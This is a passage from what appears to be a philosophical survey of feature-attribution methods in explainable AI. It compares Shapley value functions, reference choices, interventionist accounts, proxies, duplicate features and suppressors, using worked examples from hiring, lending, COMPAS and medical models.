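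In the hiring model that requires both features, for instance, the marginal scores of 0.05 for "male" and 0.45 for "lifter" are weighted averages over three comparisons. Comparing the applicant with the 10% of applicants who are neither male nor good lifters gives each feature a score of ½. Comparing him with the 40% who are male but not good lifters gives "male" 0 and "lifter" 1, and comparing him with the 50% who match him gives both features 0. The marginal rule weights the comparisons by how common each kind of reference is in the data, while a uniform reference weights all possible inputs equally.

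This is a strong argument for pluralism about references. Someone who accepts the individual comparisons has no reason to call one average of them true and another false, since both follow from the same facts by arithmetic. People who accept those comparisons can disagree only about which ones matter.

The single comparisons also fit Lipton's Difference Condition. If $x$ and $r$ have the same value for a feature, it makes no difference which of them supplies the value, so the feature scores zero. Similarly, syphilis doesn't explain why the mayor differs from the other members of his club, because they all have it.

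Averages over a reference distribution fit contrastive theory less well. Van Fraassen's contrast class has no weights, and every foil in it must be false. A reference distribution often includes inputs that get the same output as $x$, and there is no contrastive question to ask about those inputs. Half of the applicants to the moving company get the same recommendation as the man whose case we want to explain, so half of the comparisons behind his scores have no false foil.

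### Comparing inputs and comparing outputs

The question "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?" compares one model's outputs for two inputs. It is an object contrast, or in Gijsbers's terms a contrast of parallels, because the same model can give one applicant 0.28 and another 0.05.

The question "why did the model label this photo 'cat' rather than 'dog'?" has a different structure because it contrasts two labels for one photo, only one of which the model can choose. Suppose that fur raises the "cat" and "dog" scores by the same large amount. Fur then helps to explain why the cat score is higher for this photo than for a blank image, but not why the model chose "cat" rather than "dog". Shapley scores can also be computed for the gap between the two class scores. By Shapley's linearity condition, each feature's score for the gap is its Shapley score for "cat" minus its Shapley score for "dog".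 This calculation still needs a reference, so the question becomes why the cat score exceeds the dog score by more for this photo than for the reference.

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, separates several questions that a person might ask after an unfavourable decision. One is why the model returned 0 rather than 1. A narrower one is which inputs close to the person's own would have received a 1. Someone who wants to reverse the decision with little effort needs the answer to this narrower question, and attribution scores don't give it directly. If an applicant differs from a successful one in five features, the scores divide the whole difference among the five, though changing one might have been enough.

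Räz also points out that a contrast excludes some answers. If we ask how the applicant would have had to differ, we take the model for granted and leave out the possibility that the bank should have used another one. Räz also thinks that some explanations are not contrastive. For example, a model with only a few variables and a simple formula can be explained by writing the formula down. The contrasts in Proposition 1, which all hold the model fixed and vary the input, are thus one family among several.

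### Choosing the reference on purpose

Merrick and Taly turn their result into a three-step procedure called *formulate, approximate, explain*. The user first formulates a contrastive question, which determines the references. If grading software gives an essay a B+, the natural comparison is with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays. The program then samples references from that group and computes Shapley scores against each. Finally, it summarizes the scores, for instance by giving their average with a confidence interval, or by clustering them when an average would hide large effects. Merrick and Taly take the emphasis on contrast from psychology, where several authors hold that people explain a surprising outcome by comparing it with a normal one.

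They try the procedure on a model, trained on data from the lending company Lending Club, that predicts from five features whether a borrower will default. It gave one high-income applicant a risk of 0.28, high enough for a rejection. The scores depend on the reference as follows:

| Reference | Average prediction | Credit score | Address | Income | Recently opened accounts | Debt-to-income ratio |
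|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applicants | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

An applicant who wants to know why the lender rejected her while accepting others needs the second row. The difference to explain grows from 0.14 to 0.23, and most of the increase goes to three features that scored zero in the first row. Merrick and Taly say that the first row would mislead us into thinking these features unimportant for the rejection. The changes are small, and recently opened accounts have by far the highest score in both rows. But the changes are not sampling noise, since the confidence intervals are narrower than ±0.001. In the uniform row, the address has the highest score, and the score for income becomes negative.

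A pluralist can say that all three rows are correct and still criticize a lender who sends the first, because the lender would be answering a question that the applicant did not ask.

The second case shows how odd such a question can be. A model trained on the Adult Income dataset estimates the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one well-educated person, the estimate is surprisingly low, about 0.06. When the reference is the people in the data, whose average estimate is 0.24, marital status has the largest score, −0.10, and capital gain scores −0.03. With a uniform reference, capital gain scores −0.79 and no other feature scores more than 0.04 in either direction. The person's capital gain is zero, as it is for over 90% of the people in the dataset. A uniform reference spreads imaginary people evenly over all possible capital gains, so almost all of them have a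 gain above zero, and the model gives them an average probability of 0.82.

The −0.79 is a correct answer to the question of why this person's estimate is so much lower than the estimates for people who nearly all have capital gains. Merrick and Taly object that these references are irrelevant. They find more useful ones by computing scores against single people from the data and grouping the references that give similar scores. One group, 4.4% of the sample, has an average prediction of 0.99, and capital gain scores −0.70 against it. The pattern found with the uniform reference is therefore real, but it matters for few comparisons. Another group, 2.1% of the sample, has an average prediction of 0.67, and education scores −0.47 against it. Against the largest group, 55.3% of the sample, every feature scores between −0.02 and 0.02, because these people resemble the person whose estimate we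 want to explain.

### Watson's pragmatism

Merrick and Taly let the person who wants the explanation choose the reference. Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, tries to say what makes a reference a good choice, and extends pluralism from references to value functions. He rejects both *explanatory objectivism*, the view that an explanation's quality does not depend on its context, and *relativism*, the view that all explanations are equally valid. His own position, *pragmatism*, lies between them and holds that explanations may be more or less appropriate depending on who requests them and why.

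Of the marginal, conditional and causal rules (Watson calls the last "interventional"), he writes that "each is the right answer to a different question". He assigns them to different purposes:

- The marginal rule suits questions about the model itself, as when an auditor wants to know what it has learned. Impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers do no harm here, since the aim is to trace how the model behaves over its whole input space.
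- The conditional rule suits questions about the model together with the population that it serves, when causal relations are unknown or hardly apply, as with the pixels of an image. It avoids penalizing a model for its behaviour on inputs that never occur.
- The causal rule suits discovery and planning, because a person who acts on an explanation changes things in the world. It requires causal assumptions that are rarely certain.

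Watson illustrates the difference with a model that imitates the COMPAS risk tool. He assumes that age, sex and race influence the other features, such as the number of prior offences. Race then gets a higher score under the causal rule than under the marginal rule, which counts only race's direct effect on the model's output. These results are easy to reconcile, because an auditor can ask whether the model uses race as an input, while a sociologist can ask how much race matters to the predictions, directly or indirectly.

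To choose the reference, Watson uses decision theory. The user specifies an alternative outcome, any features to hold fixed, and how the remaining features may vary. Inputs that meet these conditions form a *relevant subspace*. Watson then measures how useful a set of scores is by a reward:

$$r(\tilde z) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim p}\bigl[u(a^*, h) \mid \phi(\tilde z)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi(\tilde z)$ are the scores computed against the reference $\tilde z$, $p$ is the user's degree of belief in each hypothesis $h$ after seeing the scores, $u$ is the user's utility, and $a^*$ is the action that looks best given those beliefs. The *rationality axiom* requires that no other reference group would give the user a higher expected reward. Watson proves that rational Shapley values are the only additive scores that satisfy this axiom and Shapley's four conditions.

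The theorem has a gap. Watson defines a relevant subspace without mentioning rewards, but in his proof he in effect takes "relevant" to mean "most rewarding", because he assumes that the user must have specified the subspace wrongly if another group gave a higher reward.

Bert and Ernie, two imaginary patients, show what the axiom does. Watson's model predicts the progression of diabetes, and the two men have identical medical data and the same poor prognosis. Bert can't live without bread and pasta, so he would much rather go on a low-fat diet, while Ernie loves meat and would rather cut carbohydrates. Watson computes their scores with the same model and the same value function, but against different groups of patients:

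| Patient | Preferred diet | Score: body mass index | Score: blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bert | Low-fat | 94.9 | 29.2 |
| Ernie | Low-carb | 42.6 | 66.9 |

Watson cites evidence that a low-fat diet is slightly better for losing weight and that a low-carb diet also lowers blood pressure. The scores therefore point Bert and Ernie each to the diet he prefers. By the logic of Proposition 1, changing the reference can change the scores without making either list false. But Watson stipulates that a change in either weight or blood pressure would be enough for both men, so one explanation that mentions both options would serve them equally well, and each could choose according to his taste. Watson also departs from his own advice, because he prescribes the causal rule for planning, which includes choosing a diet, but computes these scores with the conditional rule.

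Watson's example of a young Black defendant raises a more serious worry. The COMPAS model places the defendant in the highest risk group, and the defendant is deciding whether to sue its makers. Suing has a utility of 5 if the model is biased and −1 if it is not, so with a probability $p$ of bias its expected utility is $6p - 1$. The defendant starts with $p = 0.5$, which gives 2. Watson compares high-risk defendants with 356 young, low-risk defendants who also have prior offences, and finds a larger gap between the race scores of Black and white defendants than in the comparison with everyone. Both comparisons favour suing, but he prefers the comparison with low-risk defendants because it raises $p$ and hence the expected utility of suing. Any reference group that made bias look more likely would do the same, even a misleading one. The axiom measures how good the user's prospects look to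 the user rather than how accurate the scores are.

Watson considers a related objection, that users could search for a reference that confirms what they already believe. He replies that there may be no data that meet their conditions, that scores based on a handful of cases will be unstable and should fail a statistical test, and that people who have to state their reference openly will find it harder to cheat. These replies deal with users who have too little data, but are less effective against someone who chooses among several large groups that all yield stable scores.

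### How much of the disagreement comes from the baseline

If pluralism is to explain the disagreement that researchers measure, differences in the question should account for a good part of it. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true effect of every feature. In their running example the outcome is

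$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $X_2$ is 2 on average. For an input with $X_2 = 2$, a method with a baseline of zero should give this feature a score of 2. A method that uses the average as its baseline should give it 0. A ranking by size would put the feature near the top in one case and at the bottom in the other.

To remove the effect of such shifts, Koenen and Wright correlated each feature's scores across 1,000 inputs with its true effects, since adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. With standard preparation of the data (continuous features centred on zero and a separate column for each category), most methods then agreed closely with the true effects and with one another. On the real COMPAS data, they found the same rank disagreement as Krishna and colleagues, although most methods' scores for a given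 feature rose and fell together across defendants. They conclude that different baselines cause most of the disagreement.

The plain gradient was an exception. In the running example it gives $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_4$ a score of about 1 for every input. It measured contributions badly, with correlations around zero and sometimes negative, but it was very good at picking out the 10 features that mattered from a set of 20. This fits the pluralist view, since the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, not how much each feature contributes to it. But one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, sometimes did little better than guessing, and Koenen and Wright do not suggest another question that its scores would answer.

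Their data contained no correlated features or interactions, which are two of the main causes of disagreement. The study therefore supports pluralism about baselines, but it does not show how much of the disagreement on real data comes from differences in baseline.

### One question, five ways of removing a patch

A recent study of real images is harder to interpret. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, examined a neural network that marks flooded areas in satellite radar images. They replaced one patch of an image at a time and measured how far the predicted probability of water fell in the rest of the area that the network had marked as water. If it fell, the patch had supported the prediction, and if it rose, the patch had disturbed it. They compared five replacements:

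- the darkest value in the image channel
- the average background value
- a random value typical of the surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in shuffled order

The researchers state one question for all five, namely which regions influence the prediction of water in the marked area. The answers sometimes had opposite signs. In a group of images with wide rivers, replacing patches with average background made water look supportive and the background disturbing. Shuffling the pixels instead reversed these roles. Using the darkest value made nearly everything look supportive, especially the background.

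A pluralist would say the stated question is incomplete, because "influence" needs a comparison. Replacing pixels with the average background tests how much the network relies on texture and brightness. Shuffling the pixels keeps their values but destroys their arrangement, so it tests reliance on continuous shapes and edges, and the resulting maps highlight shorelines. The network can rely on both kinds of feature. Patch size matters too. Patches of 128 by 128 pixels got larger scores than patches of 8 by 8, but a large patch may cover both a river and its banks, and its score doesn't show which of them mattered.

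Schlegel and Hänsch then tested whether the maps identified regions that the network needs. They removed the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how well the network still found the water, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. In the wide-river images, the map based on average background did identify such regions, since removing 30% of the regions lowered the score to about 0.3. With the map based on the darkest value, the score stayed near 0.8 until about 70% of the regions were gone. No replacement was best for every scene type. Shuffling did well where the water was scattered in small fragments and poorly where there was a lot of it. Schlegel and Hänsch suspect that its successes were partly coincidental, because a shuffled patch that covers a narrow river mixes water with land.

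Open water looks dark in radar images, so filling a patch with the darkest value adds something like a pond when the aim was to remove information. The resulting scores may still be correct for the question of what happens if a pond appears there, but the researchers set out to answer a different question.

The test may also favour one of the five replacements. To remove a region, Schlegel and Hänsch replaced water with average background and background with average water, because random noise made the network predict water everywhere. For water, this is nearly the same operation as one of the replacements being tested. They note that such tests depend on the method of removal, but they are more critical of the disagreement than a pluralist would be. They call some of the explanations contradictory and conclude that the maps are of uncertain value unless users take into account what the replacement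 does to the model.

### How far the tolerance extends

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, bases a different pluralism on Woodward's theory. Explanations differ in kind, in his view, according to where they show us that we can intervene:

- *Diagnostic* explanations identify what in a model produced a particular output.
- *Expectation* explanations concern a model's general behaviour, and help people who can change its design.
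- *Explication* explanations aim to make an output understandable to a particular person.
- *Role* explanations concern the use of the model in society, where the thing to change may be a regulation or a human reviewer.

None of these can replace the others. A bank that proves its model is accurate in general has not shown a rejected applicant what produced her result. But the taxonomy does little to reconcile conflicting attributions, because Yao puts saliency maps (images that highlight influential pixels), LIME and Shapley values all under diagnosis. All three aim to find the input features that affect the output, so the same standard applies to them. Yao does allow that which causes are relevant depends on the contrast someone asks about, so attributions may use different references. It is harder to see how a diagnosis could name a feature that has no effect on the output.

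Räz similarly limits the role of context, which can determine what question a person is asking but cannot freely determine what counts as an answer. Someone who wants to know which nearby inputs would reverse a decision needs facts about where the model's decisions change, whatever their interest in asking.

Pluralists disagree most sharply about the conditional rule. Watson accepts it as the right tool for some purposes. Merrick and Taly reject it because it leaves the correlations between features intact and so, they argue, does not properly simulate a feature's absence. Proposition 1 requires one fixed distribution of references, so it does not cover the conditional rule, under which the references change with the features that are present. In the hiring model that looks only at sex, lifting scores zero against each individual reference, so any average of those scores is also zero, but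 the conditional rule gives lifting 0.05. The argument that made the other scores compatible therefore cannot show that this score answers "why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?", and anyone who wants to defend the rule has to find a different question that it answers.

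## The view that only interventions on the model's inputs give the right answer

Anyone who wants to keep the 0.05 that the conditional rule gives to lifting has to find a question to which it is the right answer. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that there is no such question about the model. They think that using the conditional rule confuses observing a value with setting it, and that the marginal rule is the right way to leave features out.

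### Observing an input and setting it

Suppose a hidden common cause makes three variables rise and fall together, and all three affect an outcome. In cases where the first variable is high, the other two tend to be high as well, so the average outcome reflects all three. If we intervene to set the first variable high, the other two stay as they were, and any change in the outcome is due to the first alone. To predict the result of this intervention, we have to average over the other two using their distribution across all cases, rather than only those where the first is high.

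Janzing and colleagues apply this to a model in four steps:

1. The model's inputs are distinct from the features they record. An applicant's sex is a fact about him, while the input is a number in a column that the program reads. The two normally agree, but someone can change the number without changing the man.
2. The output depends causally on the inputs alone. "Output" here means the number that the program returns, not the real-world outcome that it tries to predict.
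3. Setting some inputs cuts their link to the true features and leaves the other inputs alone. The others keep their distribution in the data, including the correlations among themselves, but they no longer correlate with the inputs that were set.
4. The expected output after such a change is therefore the marginal value function:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

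Because of this equation, some later work, such as *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), calls marginal scores "interventional". The derivation assumes only that a program's inputs cause its output, so we don't have to know whether sex influences lifting ability.

For the same reason, we can learn little from the scores about causes in the world. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of ice cream sales and drownings, which rise together although neither causes the other. A model that predicts drownings from sales will predict more drownings if someone enters a higher sales figure. Cheng and colleagues prove that changing an input affects the output on average exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, but only under strict conditions,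 including that the data omit no relevant variable, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and the model has learned the probabilities exactly.

The argument also reverses the usual account of the SHAP software. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which are hard to compute, and approximated them with marginal ones by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues hold that the approximation is the right quantity, and they wrote partly to stop others from replacing it with better estimates of the conditional averages. Work on such estimates has continued, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* sets marginal scores aside without discussing them.

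The four steps are sound as an account of how the output responds when someone changes the inputs. But they show that the conditional rule is a mistake only if explaining a prediction means describing this response. Janzing and colleagues' experiments don't support that premise. They used linear models, $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$, and took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the true contribution of feature $j$. Over 1,000 runs with simulated data, and another 1,000 with smartphone sensor data, the marginal scores were closer to this standard than the conditional ones. But the marginal rule yields exactly this formula for a linear model, so only sampling error could have made its scores differ from the standard, which a defender of the conditional rule would reject.

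### Zero for every irrelevant feature

Irrelevant features provide better support for the premise. In the men-only hiring model, intervening on the inputs gives lifting a score of zero, and Proposition 2 of Merrick and Taly generalizes this result to every irrelevant feature and every reference distribution. Under the conditional rule, even an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score if it correlates with the model's predictions, as lifting did.

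This happens with real data too. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict disease progression from ten measurements. The model used only three of them, but the conditional rule also gave nonzero scores to the other seven. They worry that a fairness auditor could see a nonzero score for a forbidden feature and wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

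Conditional scores can also mislead about the direction of an effect. In another of their examples, the model is $f = 100x + y$, and the data contain three equally common cases, with $(x, y)$ equal to (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). Raising $y$ always raises the output, yet the conditional score for $y$ is 16.1 at (1,0) and −7.9 at (1,1). The score is high at (1,0) because $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, which adds 100 to the output. The marginal scores for $y$ are −0.67 at (1,0) and 0.33 at (1,1), so the higher value of $y$ gets the higher score, as we would expect.

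Two further criticisms are weaker because they concern estimation. If the measurements are so fine that no two patients share a value for any feature, any single feature identifies the patient, and all features get equal conditional scores whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would have this effect. They tried counting nearby values as matches, but the scores then depended on how close the values had to be. Better estimates of the conditional distribution could reduce these problems, but irrelevant features would get nonzero scores even if we knew the distribution perfectly.

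Sundararajan and Najmi also object that conditional scores are not linear. They explain the case $x = 5$, $y = 5$ in data where nearly all other cases have $x = 1$ and $y$ equal to 1 or 2. For the model $y^2$, with $y$ as the only feature, $y$ scores 22.5. For the model $x$, with $x$ as the only feature, $y$ scores 0. For the sum of the two models, with both features, $y$ scores 13.25 rather than 22.5. The comparison is unfair because the list of features changes. If both features are on the list throughout, $y$ scores 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second, which add up to 13.25.

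In the example, however, adding a feature that the model ignores cut the score for $y$ from 22.5 to 11.25. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar problem about duplicates. If a harmless feature correlates perfectly with a sensitive one, two audits of what is effectively the same model will give different results depending on whether they list both features. Under the marginal rule, adding a feature that the model ignores leaves all the other scores unchanged.

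### What the view concedes and what it denies

Janzing and colleagues agree with the pluralists that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only once we specify what the input should have been instead. They choose the average over the data as this reference. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single baseline, which can be tailored to the person asking. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline that shares her age and anything else she cannot change. Those features then score zero, and the explanation concerns things she can change, such as getting a high school diploma.

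The two papers also disagree about unequal scores for features that the model treats alike, such as the marginal scores in the hiring model that requires both features. Sundararajan and Najmi consider them a defect, while Janzing and colleagues defend them because one feature's value is further from its average than the other's. That is a good reply to someone who asks about the deviation from the average, but not to someone who asks about a baseline in which both features are equal.

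Several methods give irrelevant features a score of zero but score the other features differently, so this requirement is not enough to choose one method. Quantitative Input Influence, a method older than SHAP, draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features. For the model $x_1 x_2$, with data in which half the cases are (0,0) and half are (1,1), the average output is 0.5 over the real cases but 0.25 if we draw the features separately. The scores for (1,1) therefore sum to 0.5 with the first average and 0.75 with the second. Even with the same fixed baseline, methods can divide the difference in output between features in different ways. For the model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input (5,1) and the baseline (0,0), Shapley's formula gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36.

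The view denies that conditional scores explain the model. Watson assigns the conditional rule to questions about the model together with the population it serves. Janzing and colleagues could accept that a proxy's score carries information about that population, but they would deny that it helps explain why the program returned this output.

### Inputs that never occur

The marginal rule combines values from different cases, and some of the combinations are impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent with mean zero and an engineer has added $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. To calculate the value of knowing the first two features, the marginal rule keeps both and draws the third from elsewhere in the data. Almost all the resulting inputs violate $X_3 = X_1 X_2$. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's outputs for them are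 extrapolations.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. The conditional rule requires modeling how the features are related, which takes up to $2^d$ distributions, and the marginal rule lets the explanation depend on parts of the input space where the model has learned little.

Woodward's theory gives us a way to ask whether changes of this kind are legitimate interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists his four conditions for an intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$:

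- The intervention alone determines the value of $X$.
- It does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- It has no cause that affects $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- It leaves the other causes of $Y$ unchanged, except those that lie between $X$ and $Y$.

Someone who overwrites one number in the model's input meets all four conditions, as long as she chooses the new number without looking at the other inputs. The conditional rule does not describe such an intervention, because under that rule the distribution of the remaining inputs changes as each feature becomes known.

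The intervention must also be possible, and philosophers disagree about what that requires. On the most permissive view, we replace the variable's value in the equations without asking how the change could come about. Reutlinger thinks this is enough, in an argument discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*. Woodward requires a coherent description of the change and a sound basis for working out what would follow. Changing the moon's pull is possible by Woodward's standard because we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the pull alone were different, even though there may be no physical process that could change the pull without also affecting the tides in some other way. Turning a raven into a lizard does not count as possible, since we have no coherent idea of what that would be.

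For the product feature, the conclusion depends on the distinction in Janzing and colleagues' first step. If $X_3$ is the product itself, nobody can set the three features to 2, 1 and 5, because the product of 2 and 1 is 2, not 5. Woodward calls $X$ a direct cause of $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if a possible intervention on $X$ would change $Y$ while other interventions hold the rest of the set fixed. By this definition, none of the three features can be a direct cause of the output, because once any two are fixed, the third can't be changed in a way that alters the output. The set lacks *independent fixability*, which means that interventions can produce every combination of the variables' values. Philosophers disagree about whether a causal model may contain variables that lack it.

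If $X_3$ is instead the number in the third column, the difficulty disappears, because we can type in 2, 1 and 5, run the program and read the result. Model inputs therefore meet Woodward's requirement more easily than the moon does.

Interventions on a model's inputs also pass Woodward's test for ambiguity. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, he requires that setting a cause to a given value has the same effect however the value comes about. Total cholesterol fails this test as a cause of heart disease because it is a sum of different kinds of cholesterol with different effects, and *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* treats such variables as unsuitable causes. But when total cholesterol is an input to a model, it is a single number with no such parts. "Removing" a patch of an image, however, is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol in the body, because filling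 the patch with black and shuffling its pixels can have opposite effects.

### Whether impossible inputs explain a real prediction

So the reply that we can feed any input to a model is correct, and the outputs for impossible inputs are facts about the program. It is less clear that those facts help to explain an output for a real case. Suppose that the input is (2, 1, 2), which respects the rule $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, and consider three programs that return 2 for it. They agree on every other input that can occur as well. By calculation, their scores are:

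| Program | Rule | Score: $X_1$ | Score: $X_2$ | Score: $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | Marginal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $2x_1 x_2 - x_3$ | Marginal | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Any of the three | Conditional | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 |

The marginal rule gives different scores to programs that return the same output in every real case, while the conditional rule gives them the same scores. An engineer would want the marginal scores because they show which programs depend on the third column. If the code that fills in that column breaks and writes 0, the three programs return 0, 2 and 4, so the "impossible" input can occur through a malfunction. But if the column is always correct, the −2 in the third row reflects only how the program extrapolates. When $X_3$ always equals $X_1 X_2$ in the training data, the data don't favor any of these programs over the others, so which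 one a learning algorithm produces may be an accident.

When the reference is a real case, $f(x)$ and $f(r)$ are both outputs for real inputs, so the difference the user wants explained doesn't involve impossible inputs. Impossible inputs are used only when Shapley's formula divides that difference among the features.

The division can hide discrimination from an auditor. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate illegally on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic mixtures that the SHAP software generates, so the scores make the models look fair. Proposition 2 does not rule this out, because it guarantees that an irrelevant feature scores zero, but not that a feature with a score near zero is irrelevant. The scores accurately describe the models' behaviour over all the inputs tested, but the auditor wanted to know how the models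 treat real people.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) seeks a compromise by weighting each output by the probability density $p$ of its input, so that inputs that never occur contribute nothing. The scores then divide $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$ among the features instead of $f(x) - f(x')$, and this quantity is harder to recognize as what the user asked about. The guarantee for irrelevant features is also weaker, because a feature is certain to score zero only if changing it alters neither the model's output nor the density. A proxy can therefore receive a nonzero score, as it does under the conditional rule.

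## The view that attributions must reflect the data or the world

A nonzero score for a proxy is a defect only if an attribution is supposed to describe the program and nothing else. People often want more from an explanation. A regulator may want to know whether a lender's decisions correlate with race even if the program never reads it, and a doctor may want to know which measurements carry information about a disease. Critics of the marginal rule propose two other standards for such purposes. Under the associational standard, a feature's score should reflect the information the feature carries. Under the causal standard, it should reflect what would happen if someone changed the feature in the world. The two standards conflict with each other as well as with the marginal rule.

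### Proxies and indirect influence

If the moving company replaces the model that requires both features with one that recommends every good lifter and ignores sex, no decision changes, because every good lifter in the applicant pool is male. The average output is 0.5, and the output for a rejected woman who is not a good lifter is 0, so her scores must sum to −0.5. For the old model, the marginal and conditional rules both give −0.25 to sex and −0.25 to lifting. For the new model, the marginal rule gives 0 to sex and −0.5 to lifting, but the conditional rule still gives −0.25 to each, because knowing that she is a woman is enough to predict the rejection.

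Kumar and colleagues call the dispute over such cases the *indirect influence* debate. They cite Adler and others, who count a feature as influential if it can be inferred from the model's other inputs. The classic worry is redlining, in which American lenders refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so shut out Black applicants without mentioning race. If a lending program uses an applicant's address but not their race, race is an irrelevant feature and its marginal score is always zero. Its conditional score can be far from zero, so an auditor who adds race to the list of features can detect possible redlining.

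The woman's −0.25 reflects the fact that women in this pool do badly under the new model. This alert doesn't establish whether lifting ability is a fair requirement for the job, and the program would recommend a woman who lifts well.

### What duplicate features do to the scores

An auditor who relies on conditional scores also has to decide which features to list. Suppose the company's records include a column for whether the applicant's title is "Mr", which matches sex exactly. The program does not use this column. If title is added to the list, the woman's conditional scores become −0.167 each for sex, title and lifting. The score for sex has shrunk in magnitude by a third, although the program, the applicants and the decisions have not changed.

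Kumar and colleagues derive the general formula. If feature B has an exact copy C, and A is the only other feature, then

$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[v(B) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl[v(A,B) - v(A)\bigr]$$

Without the copy, both weights would be ½. The weights shrink because the copy comes before the original in half of the orderings, and the original then adds nothing. The scores for sex and title add up to −0.333, whereas sex scored −0.25 without the copy. With eight copies, the score for sex would be −0.05, so a company could shrink an embarrassing score this way without changing its model.

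We could treat exact copies as a single player, but real features are usually correlated imperfectly, and there is no obvious degree of correlation at which to start treating two features as one. Another remedy, *asymmetric Shapley values*, averages only over orderings in which causes come before their effects. If title is an effect of sex, it then scores zero. Kumar and colleagues write that the remaining scores return to their values without the copy, but this is false if we know only that sex comes before title and weight the three permitted orderings equally, in which case sex gets −0.333 and lifting −0.167. They also consider it a significant limitation that the scores depend so heavily on how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

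### Suppressors

The conditional rule measures the information a feature provides about the model's output. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) apply a stricter associational test based on the *target*, the real outcome that the model is meant to predict. A method has the *statistical association property* if every feature to which it gives a nonzero score is statistically dependent on the target. Haufe and colleagues argue that people assume this property whenever they use attributions to check a model against expert knowledge, to make discoveries or to choose treatments.

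Most popular methods lack it because of *suppressors*, features that are unrelated to the target but that a model uses to cancel noise in another feature. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure also varies with age, a good model uses the patient's age to subtract its effect on blood pressure.

Suppose the severity of the disease, $z$, and the patient's age, $d$, are independent standard normal variables, both measured as deviations from the average. Blood pressure is $x_1 = z + d$, the recorded age is $x_2 = d$, and the target is $z$. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ predicts the target perfectly. For a patient with $z = 1$ and $d = 2$, the inputs are 3 and 2, and the output is 1. The average output is 0, so additive scores must sum to 1.

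The marginal rule multiplies each coefficient by the feature's deviation from its average, which gives 3 for blood pressure and −2 for age. For the conditional rule, we need the expected output for each group of features:

- With nothing known, it is 0.
- With only blood pressure known, it is 1.5, because severity and age contribute equally to the variation in blood pressure and each therefore accounts for half of the 3 on average.
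- With only age known, it is 0, because age carries no information about severity.
- With both known, it is 1.

Blood pressure therefore scores ½(1.5 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1.25, and age scores ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1.5) = −0.25. Age should score zero under the associational standard, so both rules fail it. Haufe and colleagues list LIME, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and permutation importance among the methods that fail in the same way.

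They are right that such scores are easy to misread. In the numerical example, the output equals $z$ and is independent of age, but a doctor who sees −2 for age may conclude that old age protects against the disease, or may distrust a perfect model for using an irrelevant fact. An auditor may make a similar mistake by treating a large score for a protected trait as evidence of discrimination. If an aptitude test is biased against one sex, a hiring program may use the applicant's sex only to remove that bias, and a large score for sex would then come from the correction.

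But the −2 correctly describes the program. If someone changed the recorded age from 2 to 0 and left the blood pressure alone, the output would rise from 1 to 3. The mistake is to infer something about the disease from this fact about the program. Haufe and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow different notions of correctness for different needs. A developer who wants to delete unused columns, for example, needs to know that the model reads age. They also note that popular tests of "faithfulness", which remove a feature and check whether the predictions get worse, will favour methods that credit suppressors, because removing a suppressor such as age does make the predictions worse.

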